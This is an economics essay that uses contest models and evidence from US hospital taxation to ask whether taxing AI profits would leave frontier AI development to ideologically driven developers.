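# Whether taxing AI profits shifts the frontier toward ideologically driven private developers

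## The claim that a profit tax selects for ideologically driven developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. Training such a model costs a great deal before it earns anything, and developers are to some extent racing, since each expects to gain more by finishing first than second. Politicians and economists have proposed taxing the winners' profits, usually to share the gains or to support people who lose work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how the idea moved within a few years from academic debates about "robot taxes" to concrete proposals by US senators.

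Such a tax may also change who runs the race. Economists call a change in who takes part, as distinct from a change in how the participants behave, a selection effect. A profit-seeking developer is one whose controllers stay only while the expected after-tax return beats their other uses of the money. An ideologically driven developer is one whose controllers would carry on, for reasons of mission, power or belief, at returns a profit-seeker would refuse. The worry is that a profit tax drives out the profit-seekers and leaves the frontier to people whom money does not much influence. Four things have to be true for that to happen:

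1. Lower after-tax returns make some developers leave the frontier, or keep some from ever entering.
2. Those who leave are mostly profit-seekers.
3. Those who stay can still pay for frontier training.
4. Those who stay race harder, or respond less to money.

Each step can fail without the others. If expected returns are far above what any developer requires, the tax takes part of the surplus and no developer leaves. If the idealistic developers are also the poorest, they could be the ones who leave. Those who stay might depend on investors who leave. The last step combines two concerns, that the remaining developers will race harder now and that they will be less responsive to later taxes. Responsiveness is the percentage change in a developer's racing effort when the after-tax share it keeps changes by one percent. A developer with a responsiveness near zero will spend about as much after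 the next tax rise as before it, so a government could no longer rely on taxes to slow the race.

### Profit, rent and the decision to leave

Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on a model that will bring in $115 million after one year. The same money would earn 10 percent after tax in another investment of equal risk. Of the $15 million profit, $10 million is the normal return, which is what the money would have earned elsewhere. The other $5 million is economic rent, the profit beyond what is needed to make the investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) base their advice in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* on this distinction, because a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency, while a tax on the normal return discourages investment.

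If the government takes half of the whole profit, the developer keeps $7.5 million. That is less than the $10 million available elsewhere, so a profit-seeker leaves. A second developer faces the same figures, but its controllers would give up $5 million to be the ones who built the model. This $5 million is the non-monetary value they place on winning. Staying is therefore worth $12.5 million to them, and they stay. After the tax, only the ideologically driven developer remains in the race.

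A tax on the rent alone would have no such effect. At 50 percent, it would take $2.5 million of the $5 million rent and leave the profit-seeker $12.5 million, so it stays too. A government can get the same result without measuring the rent by using a cash-flow tax, an idea that goes back at least to the economist E. Cary Brown in 1948. The developer deducts all its spending at once, and the state refunds its share of any loss. At a rate of 50 percent, the state hands back $50 million of the outlay at the start and takes $57.5 million of the receipts at the end. The developer has put in $50 million of its own and received $57.5 million, a return of 15 percent, the same as without the tax. The state is in effect a silent partner with a half share, so the tax doesn't change whether the project is worth doing. (The refund also halves the outlay of an ideologically driven developer, while the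 state takes no share of the project's non-monetary value to that developer.) *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) describes another route, a yearly allowance on the company's capital. If the allowance equals the normal return, the tax doesn't change the return at which an investment breaks even.

Real taxes fall short of this, and in a race the shortfalls are large. The most serious one is in how they treat risk. As Korinek and Lockwood point out, a high return after the fact may be a reward for having taken a gamble. If ten developers each stake $100 million on a race that one of them will win, for a prize of $1.1 billion, each can expect $110 million back on average, which is the normal return and contains no rent. Yet the winner ends up with a profit of $1 billion, which looks like a windfall to a tax authority. If the state takes half of that profit and gives the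 nine losers nothing, each developer's expected payback falls from $110 million to $60 million, and no profit-seeker would enter. Under a cash-flow tax at the same rate, each would risk $50 million for an expected $55 million, and all ten would still enter.

Governments rarely refund losses in full, and Korinek and Lockwood describe the equal treatment of gains and losses as difficult to achieve. How much this hurts a company depends on what else it owns. After the United States made its write-offs for equipment much more generous in 1981, many firms had more deductions than income to set them against. Firms with profits from other business could use the deductions at once, while young firms had to wait. An AI developer inside a profitable conglomerate would have the same advantage over an independent one today, regardless of either developer's ideology. Incomplete refunds therefore select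 for developers with other profits, rather than for the ideologically driven developers that the claim predicts.

The first step is less certain because companies can respond to a tax by moving abroad. Hebous and colleagues warn that multinationals can shift profits to other countries, and that a temporary tax may disturb investment more than a permanent one. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI services by the token (the small unit of text that models process), concedes that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. A developer that moves abroad to avoid the tax still competes at the frontier, so the mix of motives among the world's frontier developers doesn't change.

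A profit tax might also do very little for years. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* explains that companies that reinvest heavily can deduct that investment from their profits, which leaves them with little taxable income. Any effect would then come from the tax they expect to pay later, when the investment pays off.

### The pull of a calling

The mechanism behind the second step comes from research on careers. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl argue in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017) that taxes weaken the material reasons for choosing a profession and so strengthen the relative appeal of a "calling", work that pays less but attracts people for other reasons. (This is Benjamin Lockwood, not Lee Lockwood, who wrote with Korinek.) Suppose someone could earn $400,000 in finance or $150,000 in research. Without taxes, and leaving working hours aside, this person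 would choose research only if they valued doing it instead of finance at more than $250,000 a year. A flat 40 percent tax reduces the gap in take-home pay to $150,000, so a weaker preference for research is enough.

In the working-paper version, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) model workers who differ in how productive they are in each profession and how much they enjoy it, and who choose the profession and hours that are best for them after tax. They fit the model to the United States in 2005, with eleven skilled professions and one group for everybody else, and use other studies' estimates of how much each profession helps or harms the rest of society. The estimated benefit to others is worth 16.7 percent of all income for research and 7.3 percent for teaching, while finance causes an estimated loss of 1.4 percent. With these estimates, the tax schedule that maximizes total welfare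 has slightly negative rates on incomes up to $100,000 and a rate of 37 percent above $1 million, even though redistribution has no value in itself in the model.

The gain is small, 1.2 percent compared with having no income tax, because few people change profession. With no income tax, 5.7 percent of the model's skilled workers are in finance and 5.9 percent in research. Under the best schedule, the shares are 5.3 and 6.2 percent. Even the far steeper American schedule of 1980 only brings them to 4.7 and 6.3 percent. A researcher and a trader on the same pay owe the same income tax, and Lockwood and colleagues find that a subsidy aimed at research would achieve more than 40 times as much. Their estimate of how readily people change profession when relative pay changes is also uncertain, because they knew of no earlier estimate and inferred theirs from the growth of pay and employment in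 finance between 1980 and 2005.

So the model supports the direction of the sorting but gives some reason to doubt its size, at least for workers. The effect on developers could be larger or smaller. A weak incentive moves a small share of millions of workers, but among a handful of developers it moves either an entire company or nobody. Frontier developers, unlike teachers, also usually need investors, which could weaken the sorting.

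Then there is the question of whether callings are good for other people. Lockwood and colleagues take them to be useful on balance, but this comes from the estimates they feed in and could have come out otherwise. In a simplified version of their model, with one well-paid and one less well-paid skilled profession, the best top tax rate when only the choice of profession responds to tax is

τ = (e_L − r × e_H) / (r − 1)

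Here e_L and e_H are the benefit to others of each dollar earned in the lower-paid and the higher-paid profession, and r is the ratio of the higher pay to the lower. With the paper's values of 2.67, −0.24 and 4.7, the rate is 103 percent, which pushes people toward the lower-paid profession as hard as a tax can. If e_L is −2.67 instead and the other values stay the same, the rate becomes −42 percent, a subsidy for staying in the higher-paid profession. The claim about AI assumes that kind of reversal. The worry is that the motive that survives the tax is the wish to win the race, and that this wish harms others more than the wish to get rich does.

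### Whether the race would be calmer without profit

Some people who worry about AI have predicted the opposite. A 2023 proposal to tax away AI profits, at 80 percent or more in its boldest form, argued that profit is the main driver of the AI race. It argued that the tax would reduce investment in new models, shift the remaining incentives towards safety, and make it easier for the remaining developers to coordinate. Non-profit research would be untaxed, and the revenue would fund safety research. The proposal acknowledged that other motives would remain, such as researchers' desire for a prominent publication, but described them as much weaker than profit.

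A founder who wants to decide what the most capable AI systems are for has a stronger motive than a researcher who wants a paper. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* is about such people. It criticizes the "windfall clause", a pledge that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate much of their profit if it becomes enormous. The paper argues that chief executives would, in practice, choose where the donations go. One who owns a tenth of the company would get 5 percent of the profits instead of 10, but would also have a say over another 50 percent, and so would have more reason to win. Rivals would also have more reason to fear losing. An executive beaten by an ordinary company probably holds some of its shares through a pension or an index fund, but gets no such consolation when a political opponent wins and controls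 the money.

Only part of this applies to a tax, which sends the money to the treasury and gives the chief executive no fund to direct. Shareholders can still divide a profit, and own part of both sides, far more easily than two founders with opposed aims can divide control. Earlier theory supports the same conclusion. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. A profit tax lowers the financial part of that value, so most of the value remains for a developer that races mainly for other things.

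The third step is also disputed. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* discusses the objection that investors would desert companies that had signed the pledge, making a public-spirited winner less likely. A compulsory tax treats rivals in the same country alike, but a developer that depends on outside capital (money from investors who expect a return but do not control the developer) is still exposed to anything that lowers that return, however devoted its founders are. Some observers go further, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power already have enough leverage to force every leading developer to maximize profit. If they are right, there would be no ideologically driven developers at the frontier for a tax to select.

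### Telling the developers apart

There appears to be no study of this selection effect in AI. In their introduction, Faivre and Cen list limitations of AI taxes, including lost innovation, flight to other jurisdictions and political capture, but they don't list a change in the motives of the developers who stay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a profit tax under monopoly and under competition, and leaves to future research whether monopoly spurs AI development enough to outweigh its costs. The evidence has to come from similar cases, each of which bears on one or two of the four steps.

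The developer's motive also matters. "Mission" here means a purpose the developer has set itself, such as making AI safe or spreading its benefits. A developer that races only because it distrusts its rivals has a different motive, and could slow down if they did.

Developers motivated by power want to control what the technology does or to have the status that comes with it, so they would see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead. Those motivated by belief hold a conviction about AI itself, such as that it must arrive soon or that a certain country must have it first, and the effect of that conviction depends on what it is. The hope that developers will coordinate once profit is gone is therefore most plausible for those motivated by mission and least plausible for those motivated by power.

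Nobody can observe these motives directly. Founders have a reason to talk about a mission whether or not they believe in it, because it attracts staff. Motives also differ within a company. Nottingham estimates in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that fewer than 100 research leads have the skill to build superintelligence, and that many of them will not simply go to the firm that pays most.

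Who controls a company and who funds it are more visible than its ideology and are a better basis for sorting developers. A founder who holds the votes and supplies the money can operate at a loss until that money runs out, while a founder who holds the votes but relies on other people's money can do so only as long as they keep providing it. Where ordinary shareholders hold the votes and supply the money, a return below what they could earn elsewhere should be enough to end the effort.

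## A worked example: four developers under three kinds of tax

Economists model these races as contests, in which participants spend money for a chance at one prize and nobody recovers what they spent. The simplest version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. In his model, a participant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a developer that does a quarter of the spending has a one-in-four chance of winning.

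Suppose four AI developers compete in such a contest for a money prize of 100, which could stand for $100 billion. Two are profit-seekers, so winning is worth 100 to each. The other two are ideologically driven, and their controllers place an additional non-monetary value, m, of 50 on winning, so it is worth 150 to each. All four know these values, choose their spending at the same time and care only about the average outcome. Spending includes the normal return on capital, so a developer breaks even when its expected winnings equal its spending. The figures are illustrative.

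### The race without a tax

Let V be what winning is worth to a developer, x its own spending and X the total spending of all developers. The developer's expected gain is V × x/X − x. It keeps adding to its spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when

V(X − x)/X² = 1

Rearranging gives x/X = 1 − X/V. Since x/X is the developer's chance of winning, that chance is 1 − X/V. The chances of the n developers that take part must add up to 1, so

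X = (n − 1) / Σ(1/V)

where Σ(1/V) is the sum of 1/V over those n developers. Here the sum is 2/100 + 2/150, or 1/30, and total spending is 3 × 30 = 90. Each profit-seeker wins with a chance of 1 − 90/100, or 10 percent, and spends 9. Each ideologically driven developer wins with a chance of 1 − 90/150, or 40 percent, and spends 36. The profit-seekers expect to gain 1 each. The ideologically driven developers expect to gain 24 each, of which only 4 is money.

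A developer takes part only if V is greater than total spending, X. A newcomer's first unit of spending buys about a 1/X chance of winning, which is worth V/X. If V is less than X, that chance is worth less than the unit spent, so the developer is better off staying out. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the contest for any number of participants with different valuations. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, set out the full result that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which those who value the prize most spend most and those with the lowest valuations may spend nothing.

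A moderate difference in valuation therefore has a large effect on who wins. A profit-seeker values winning two-thirds as much as an ideologically driven developer does but is only a quarter as likely to win. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why so few groups compete for political favors and why they spend so little compared with what the favors are worth. Low valuations discourage contenders from entering.

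### A tax on the prize

A prize tax takes part of the winner's gains, with no deduction for spending on the race. At 50 percent, it leaves a money prize of 50. The state cannot tax m, so winning is now worth 50 to a profit-seeker and 100 to an ideologically driven developer. The formula gives total spending of 3/(2/50 + 2/100) = 50. A profit-seeker's chance of winning is 1 − 50/50 = 0, so both profit-seekers drop out. The two ideologically driven developers spend 25 each, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

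The rate at which this happens depends on m and on how many ideologically driven developers there are. If there are k of them, they spend a total of (k − 1)/k times V when they race alone. The profit-seekers leave once their own valuation falls to that level, which works out as

(1 − t)π ≤ (k − 1)m

where π is the money prize and t the tax rate. With two ideologically driven developers, the profit-seekers leave when the after-tax prize falls to 50, at a rate of 50 percent. If m were 10, they would stay until the rate reached 90 percent. With only one ideologically driven developer, they would stay at any rate below 100 percent, because that developer would have no equally determined rival to push spending up. With three, the profit-seekers would be out of the race before there was any tax. The number of profit-seekers makes no difference to the threshold.

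Each remaining developer spends less with the tax than without it, 25 instead of 36. If the two profit-seekers had left and there were no tax, each remaining developer would have spent 37.5. Losing two rivals therefore adds 1.5 to each one's spending, and the lower prize takes away 12.5. Losing rivals does not always increase a developer's spending. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros, 2006) shows that an extra player always raises total spending and lowers everyone else's chances of winning, but can raise or lower any one player's spending.

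The tax has a much larger effect on who wins, raising the chance that the winner is ideologically driven from 80 percent to 100 percent. It also raises each ideologically driven developer's expected gain, including the non-monetary part, from 24 to 25, because losing its weaker rivals is worth slightly more to the developer than the half of the money that the tax takes. Such a developer would have no reason to lobby against this tax, but it would have one at higher rates, such as 80 percent, where its expected gain is 17.5.

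Even a 100 percent tax doesn't end the race, because winning is still worth 50 to each of the two ideologically driven developers. Together they spend 25. If all four developers were profit-seekers, total spending would be 75 without a tax, 37.5 with a 50 percent tax and zero with a 100 percent tax.

### How much the next tax rise achieves

When equally matched developers race each other, each spends a fixed fraction of what winning is worth to it. With two developers, the fraction is a quarter. Winning is worth (1 − t)π + m, and only the first part of this changes with the tax. The developer's responsiveness is therefore that part's share of the whole:

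responsiveness = (1 − t)π / ((1 − t)π + m)

For a profit-seeker, m is zero, so the responsiveness is 1 at every tax rate. For an ideologically driven developer with the values used here, it is 0.67 with no tax, 0.5 at a tax of 50 percent and 0.29 at 80 percent. Each increase makes the next one less effective, because the part of the prize that the state can tax shrinks while m stays the same.

In a mixed field, each developer also reacts to the others. Starting from no tax, a 1 percent cut in the after-tax share lowers each profit-seeker's spending by about 2.1 percent, each ideologically driven developer's by about 0.6 percent, and total spending by 0.87 percent. At a tax rate slightly below 50 percent, just before the profit-seekers leave, the same cut still lowers total spending by 0.83 percent, but just after they leave, it lowers it by 0.5 percent. Because no developer's goals change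 between those two rates, the drop is purely a selection effect. It is the example's strongest support for the worry about losing control of the race through taxes.

Spending still responds substantially to the tax. Raising the tax from 50 to 100 percent halves the remaining spending, from 50 to 25. The race would be almost insensitive to money only if m were several times the after-tax prize.

### Sharing the cost, or adding to it

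A cash-flow tax leaves a lone investor's decision unchanged, but it is not neutral in a race against ideologically driven rivals. At a rate of 50 percent, a developer pays half of its spending and keeps half of the money prize. A profit-seeker's costs and prize therefore shrink in proportion, and V is still 100. An ideologically driven developer also pays half of its spending but keeps all of m, so winning is worth 100 + 50/0.5 = 200 relative to its reduced costs.

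With valuations of 100 and 200, total spending is 3/(2/100 + 2/200) = 100, and the profit-seekers' chance is again zero. The tax does not affect them directly, but they leave because their rivals now spend 50 each. Total spending rises from 90 to 100, which speeds up the race. The state collects 50 from the winner and refunds 50 to the two remaining developers, so it raises no net revenue.

The cash-flow tax and the prize tax drive out the profit-seekers at the same tax rate because winning chances depend only on the ratio between the developers' valuations, and both taxes change that ratio from 1.5 to 2 when the rate is 50 percent. But total spending under the cash-flow tax is always 1/(1 − t) times as high as under a prize tax at the same rate t, or twice as high at 50 percent.

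Ordinary profit taxes, which allow deductions but rarely refund losses in full, fall between the two pure taxes. Suppose the winner deducts its own spending and the losers, who have no other income, receive nothing. At a rate of 50 percent, the two ideologically driven developers spend 80 in total. The profit-seekers leave at a rate of about 23 percent, much earlier than under either pure tax. Only the winner can use the deduction, so it is worth more to developers that already have the best chances.

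An effort tax of 100 percent, by contrast, makes a developer pay one unit of tax for each unit it spends on the race. This halves the value of winning relative to the cost of trying, for all four developers and for both parts of the prize. The valuations fall to 50 and 75, their ratio stays at 1.5, and total spending falls to 45. Each profit-seeker still has a 10 percent chance of winning, and each ideologically driven developer still has a 40 percent chance.

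| Tax | V, profit-seekers | V, ideologically driven | Total spending | Chance of each profit-seeker | Chance of each ideologically driven developer | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 90 | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Prize tax, 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Prize tax, 100% | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| Cash-flow tax, 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Effort tax, 100% | 50 | 75 | 45 | 10% | 40% | 45 |

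*V is what winning is worth for each unit of spending that the developer has to pay for. Net revenue is what the state expects to collect after refunds.*

The 100 percent effort tax and the 50 percent prize tax in the table have different bases, so their rates are not directly comparable. An 80 percent effort tax would reduce total spending to 50, the same as the 50 percent prize tax, and all four developers would still take part. It would raise 40, compared with 50 from the prize tax.

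The effort tax also costs the developers nothing overall. A profit-seeker that used to spend 9 on the race now spends 4.5 and pays 4.5 in tax, for the same chance of the same prize. In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) considered taxes on realized profits and taxes on spending in contests. They found conditions under which a tax raises revenue without reducing the firms' profits, or without reducing their efforts. The 100 percent effort tax is an example of the first case. A cash-flow tax on four profit-seekers would be an example of the second, because they would go on spending 75 at any rate below 100 percent.

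Developers that respond little to a profit tax may therefore still respond strongly to another kind of tax. If only the two ideologically driven developers were left and there were no other tax, a 100 percent effort tax would halve their spending from 75 to 37.5, just as it would halve spending by profit-seekers. An effort tax makes competing more expensive whatever a developer's reason for wanting to win. This result depends on the tax covering every way of getting ahead. If it covered only computing power, developers could spend more on researchers or data instead, and those willing to pay the most to win would have the most reason to look for substitutes.

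Much of the literature on contests treats spending on activities such as lobbying as waste, so less of it is better. Spending on frontier AI, however, produces models that people use, and a tax that halves this spending also delays those models. A lower total in the table means a less intense race, but whether that is a better outcome depends on how much the spending was worth to others and how much risk it created.

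### When outside investors pay

So far the controllers have spent whatever they liked. Outside investors have no share in m, so an ideologically driven developer that depends on them has to offer a money return that at least covers the spending. Each unit of spending buys a chance of 1/X at the after-tax money prize. Investors break even only if

X ≤ (1 − t)π

The developers together cannot spend more than the after-tax prize. Without a tax, this limit has no effect because they spend 90 for a prize of 100. With a 50 percent tax on the prize, the two remaining developers together spend 50 for an after-tax prize of 50, so their investors just break even.

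Above 50 percent, the limit keeps the developers from spending as much as they would like. At 80 percent, the prize is worth only 20 in money. The two developers would like to spend 17.5 each, but each developer's investors would get back only 10 on average. If the two split the available total of 20 equally, each can spend 10. At 100 percent, investors provide nothing because they can expect nothing back, so the race stops. Developers with their own money would still spend 12.5 each.

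The limit also restores spending's responsiveness to the tax. At tax rates above 50 percent, total spending equals (1 − t)π, which falls in proportion to the after-tax share. Responsiveness is therefore 1, the same as for profit-seekers, even though the controllers are as devoted to their cause as before. The profit-seekers still have no reason to return, because at that level of spending they could at best break even. A high prize tax on developers that need outside capital would leave only the ideologically driven in the race, but raising the tax further would still slow it.

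Controllers can get around the limit if they are willing to lose their own money. At an 80 percent tax, each would have to put in 7.5 without expecting to recover it. If only one can do this, the other developer still depends on investors, who will withdraw if total spending exceeds 20. The self-funded developer therefore spends about 14.3, leaving its rival 5.7, and wins 71 percent of the time instead of half. As the tax rate approaches 100 percent, its chance of winning does too, even though it spends very little. A high enough prize tax therefore also favors ideologically driven developers with private fortunes over those without.

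Outside investors also cap the damage a cash-flow tax can do. Their share of the costs equals their share of the proceeds at any tax rate (half of each at 50 percent), so they break even as long as total spending is no more than 100. Without them, a cash-flow tax of 80 percent would lead the two ideologically driven developers to spend 175 for a money prize of 100. The state would refund 140 and collect 80, a loss of 60. With investors who have to break even, spending would stop at 100 and the state's refunds would equal its receipts.

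### Other rules for winning

Tullock's rule is convenient, and some of the results hold more widely, but there is no evidence that AI races follow it exactly. An effort tax leaves winning chances unchanged under any rule in which only relative spending matters, because relative spending stays the same if everyone's costs double and everyone spends half as much. Under the same condition, the responsiveness formula holds for a race between equals, and a cash-flow tax leads to 1/(1 − t) times as much spending as a prize tax.

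The point at which profit-seekers leave is much more sensitive to the rule. Under Tullock's rule, each unit of spending counts the same as the last. If later units count for less, even a small outlay buys a worthwhile chance and nobody leaves. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) gives a formula for a contest in which each further unit of effort costs more than the one before and every participant keeps a positive chance. With the valuations used here, each profit-seeker's chance under that formula would be 21 percent without a tax, 19 percent with a 50 percent prize tax, and 10 percent with a 90 percent prize tax. The selection effect remains, but is so gradual that a realistic tax would hardly change who wins.

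Increasing returns have the opposite effect. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that participants whose spending has increasing returns drop out abruptly once total effort in the contest passes a threshold. Whether they stay can also depend on who else is competing and how much each of them spends, so the same tax could leave different sets of developers in the race. Frontier training probably has increasing returns to some degree, since half the money needed for a leading model may buy very little. If so, profit-seekers might stay through several small tax increases and then all leave at once.

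How far spending falls also depends on the rule that sets the odds of winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, all the developers are alike, and the odds depend on how many months one arrives before another. When the commercial prize falls from half of what is at stake to a quarter, they cut the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable from 50 percent to 8.4 percent. That share falls by more than four-fifths, while the prize falls by two-thirds if the rest of what is at stake stays the same. Under Tullock's rule, profit-seekers would cut their spending by exactly two-thirds. The stronger reaction has to do with the shared danger in that model, which gives developers a reason to slow down once the prize is small enough.

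The most extreme alternative is an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender always wins. With these valuations, the profit-seekers would stay out even without a tax, because two rivals would always be willing to outspend them. The two ideologically driven developers would spend 150 between them on average, which is more than the money prize, so developers that relied on outside investors could not sustain this. A 50 percent prize tax would lower the average to 100, a 50 percent cash-flow tax would raise it to 200, and a 100 percent effort tax would halve it to 75. The taxes move total spending in the same directions as before, but they have no selection effect because the profit-seekers were already out.

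A gap between the top two spenders matters more in an all-pay auction than under Tullock's rule. In *Contest effort*, Mealem and Nitzan compare total spending under the two rules, and their formulas can be applied to a race between one profit-seeker and one ideologically driven developer. A 50 percent prize tax reduces total spending from 60 to 33 under Tullock's rule, and from 83 to 37.5 in the all-pay auction. Spending falls more steeply in the auction because the tax also widens the gap, and a developer that is far keener than its only rival doesn't have to try as hard.

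Removing the keenest competitor can therefore increase total spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, explain why. If one bidder values the prize far more than the others do, the others hold back, and without that bidder they compete more fiercely. Suppose winning is worth 150 to one developer, 100 to another and 95 to a third. In an all-pay auction, they would spend 83 in total on average. If the government barred the first developer, the other two would spend an average total of 93.

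So a government that tried to calm the race by shutting out the most ideologically driven developer could intensify it. Under Tullock's rule, with the same three valuations, barring the first developer would instead reduce total spending from 74 to 49. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the exclusion result never applies under that rule. Fang also showed that a cap on spending, which can increase total spending in a two-bidder all-pay auction, cannot do so under Tullock's rule. The limit that investors impose may therefore be less reliable in a race that the highest spender always wins.

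The exclusion result also assumes that everybody knows what winning is worth to everybody else. According to *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, the result fails when the contest's organizer knows only that the bidders' valuations are independent draws from the same distribution, provided that distribution meets a standard regularity condition. Founders' motives are hard to observe, so a government that wanted to use the result would often not know which developer to exclude.

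## American hospitals: taxed owners and tax-exempt rivals

In the United States, for-profit and nonprofit hospitals compete for the same patients, but only the for-profits pay tax on their profits. If a profit tax pushes profit-seekers out of a market, nonprofits should have a larger market share where tax rates are higher. Hospitals therefore offer a statistical test of the first two steps of the claim, that a tax makes some competitors leave or stay out and that most of these competitors are profit-seekers.

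A nonprofit hospital may earn a profit, but it must have a charitable purpose and cannot distribute profits to owners. It is exempt from federal and state income taxes and from property tax, it can borrow through tax-exempt bonds, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Gentry and Penrod (1998), in *The Tax Benefits of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, counted 4,996 general short-term hospitals in 1995, of which 59 percent were nonprofit, 15 percent for-profit and 26 percent governmental. They valued the income tax exemption at $4.6 billion that year and the property tax exemption at $1.7 billion. Because a hospital without profits gains nothing from the income tax exemption, the exemption is worth most to the most profitable nonprofits. Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* (2026) puts the tax subsidy for nonprofit hospitals at roughly $37 billion in 2021.

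### Market shares where taxes differ

*The Property Tax Exemption for Nonprofits* (Sjoquist and Stoycheva, 2008) describes an early test that Henry Hansmann published in 1987. He compared the 50 states in 1975 across four industries: hospitals, nursing homes, vocational schools, and primary and secondary schools. In all four, nonprofits tended to have a larger share where property taxes were higher, but the relationship was statistically significant only for vocational schools. When he used the largest city in each state instead, he found no significant relationship. Nonprofit shares were also larger where state corporate income taxes were higher, and those results were generally significant.

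In *Do Higher Property Tax Rates Increase the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals?*, Chang and Tuckman (1990) used county data from Tennessee for 1982 to 1985 and measured market share by patient days. Because many counties had one hospital or none, they used a Tobit model, which is designed for outcomes that often sit at a limit such as zero. Higher property taxes made it more likely that a county had only one hospital, but no more likely that the hospital was nonprofit. Sjoquist and Stoycheva report that the tax's estimated effect on the nonprofit share was negative and significant. Taken at face value, these results support the first step, that the tax reduces the number of hospitals, but not the second, that it favors the exempt ones.

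Three years later, Gulley and Santerre (1993), in *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals*, reached a more favorable result. They followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia at five-year intervals from 1967 to 1987, measured market share by beds, and allowed the share of government hospitals to vary with taxes as well. Higher corporate income taxes and higher property taxes both went with a larger nonprofit share. The effect of the property tax was small. A 1 percent increase in the rate went with a 0.041 percent increase in the nonprofit share, so if nonprofits had 60 percent of the beds, doubling the rate would raise their share to slightly less than 62 percent.

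Only a higher corporate income tax went with a significantly lower for-profit share. Larson and Carroll's *Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not* found that higher property taxes went with a smaller share for public hospitals, which, like nonprofits, generally don't pay the tax. At least part of the share nonprofits gained under a higher property tax therefore came from public hospitals rather than from taxed rivals.

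Sjoquist and Stoycheva also cover two studies of the corporate income tax alone. Mullner and Hadley (1984) found that changes in state rates between 1972 and 1983 had no significant effect on the for-profit share. Hu (2006) used 35 years of national data and state data for 1975 to 2000, and found that nonprofits had a larger share of both beds and admissions when the tax was higher. In three of the four studies, then, a higher corporate income tax went with a larger nonprofit share. The evidence on property tax is much weaker, but a hospital owes property tax whether or not it makes a profit, so the corporate income tax is the better guide to a profit tax.

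Comparisons between states can mislead, however, because states also regulate who may own a hospital. *Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* (Liew and Murphy, 2024) notes that New York bars publicly traded companies from owning hospitals, and that Connecticut, Vermont, Minnesota and Hawaii have almost no for-profit hospitals. If states that discourage for-profits also tend to have higher taxes, the taxes will appear to favor nonprofits even if they have no effect.

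Market shares also don't show whether for-profits left or nonprofits moved in. Larson and Carroll cite Harrison (2008), who concluded that nonprofits competing directly with for-profits seek out states with high property taxes, where their exemption gives them the biggest advantage. That would raise the nonprofit share even if no for-profit left. Sjoquist and Stoycheva note that research had concentrated on explaining existing shares, and they call for studies of entry and exit.

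### The tax cut of 2017

Liew and Murphy examined the reverse case, a tax cut. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, passed in December 2017, lowered the top federal corporate tax rate from 35 percent to a flat 21 percent. It also let companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment instead of half. Nonprofits gained nothing from either change, and some had to pay a new tax on executive salaries above $1 million.

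The study uses hospitals' annual reports to the federal Medicare program for 2015 to 2019, covering 2,582 hospitals. It leaves out states where less than 10 percent of hospitals were for-profit. For each year, it compares spending at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals and measures how far the gap was from its 2017 level.

| Comparison | Spending on | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
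| Each hospital with itself over time | Equipment | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.18† | 0.14 |
| | Buildings | 0.51† | 0.12 | 0.55† | 0.23 |
| Missing figures counted as zero | Equipment | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15† | 0.14† |
| | Buildings | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.19† | 0.14† |
| Republican states | Equipment | 0.12† | 0.06 | 0.17† | 0.12† |
| | Buildings | 0.15† | −0.06 | 0.22† | 0.15† |
| Democratic states | Equipment | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
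| | Buildings | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

*Estimates from Liew and Murphy of for-profits' spending relative to nonprofits', compared with 2017, in logarithms. A value of 0.18 means about 20 percent more, and 0.55 about 73 percent more. † marks results that are significant at the 5 percent level. States are grouped by their vote in the 2016 presidential election.*

For-profits invested more than nonprofits after the tax cut, especially in 2018. Spending on salaries did not change significantly. In the first comparison, however, for-profits invested nearly as much relative to nonprofits in 2015 as in 2018, so part of the apparent rise could be a recovery from an unusually low 2017. Liew and Murphy attribute the 2015 figures to gaps in that year's data. The 2015 difference shrinks when missing figures count as zero, but it remains significant in Republican states.

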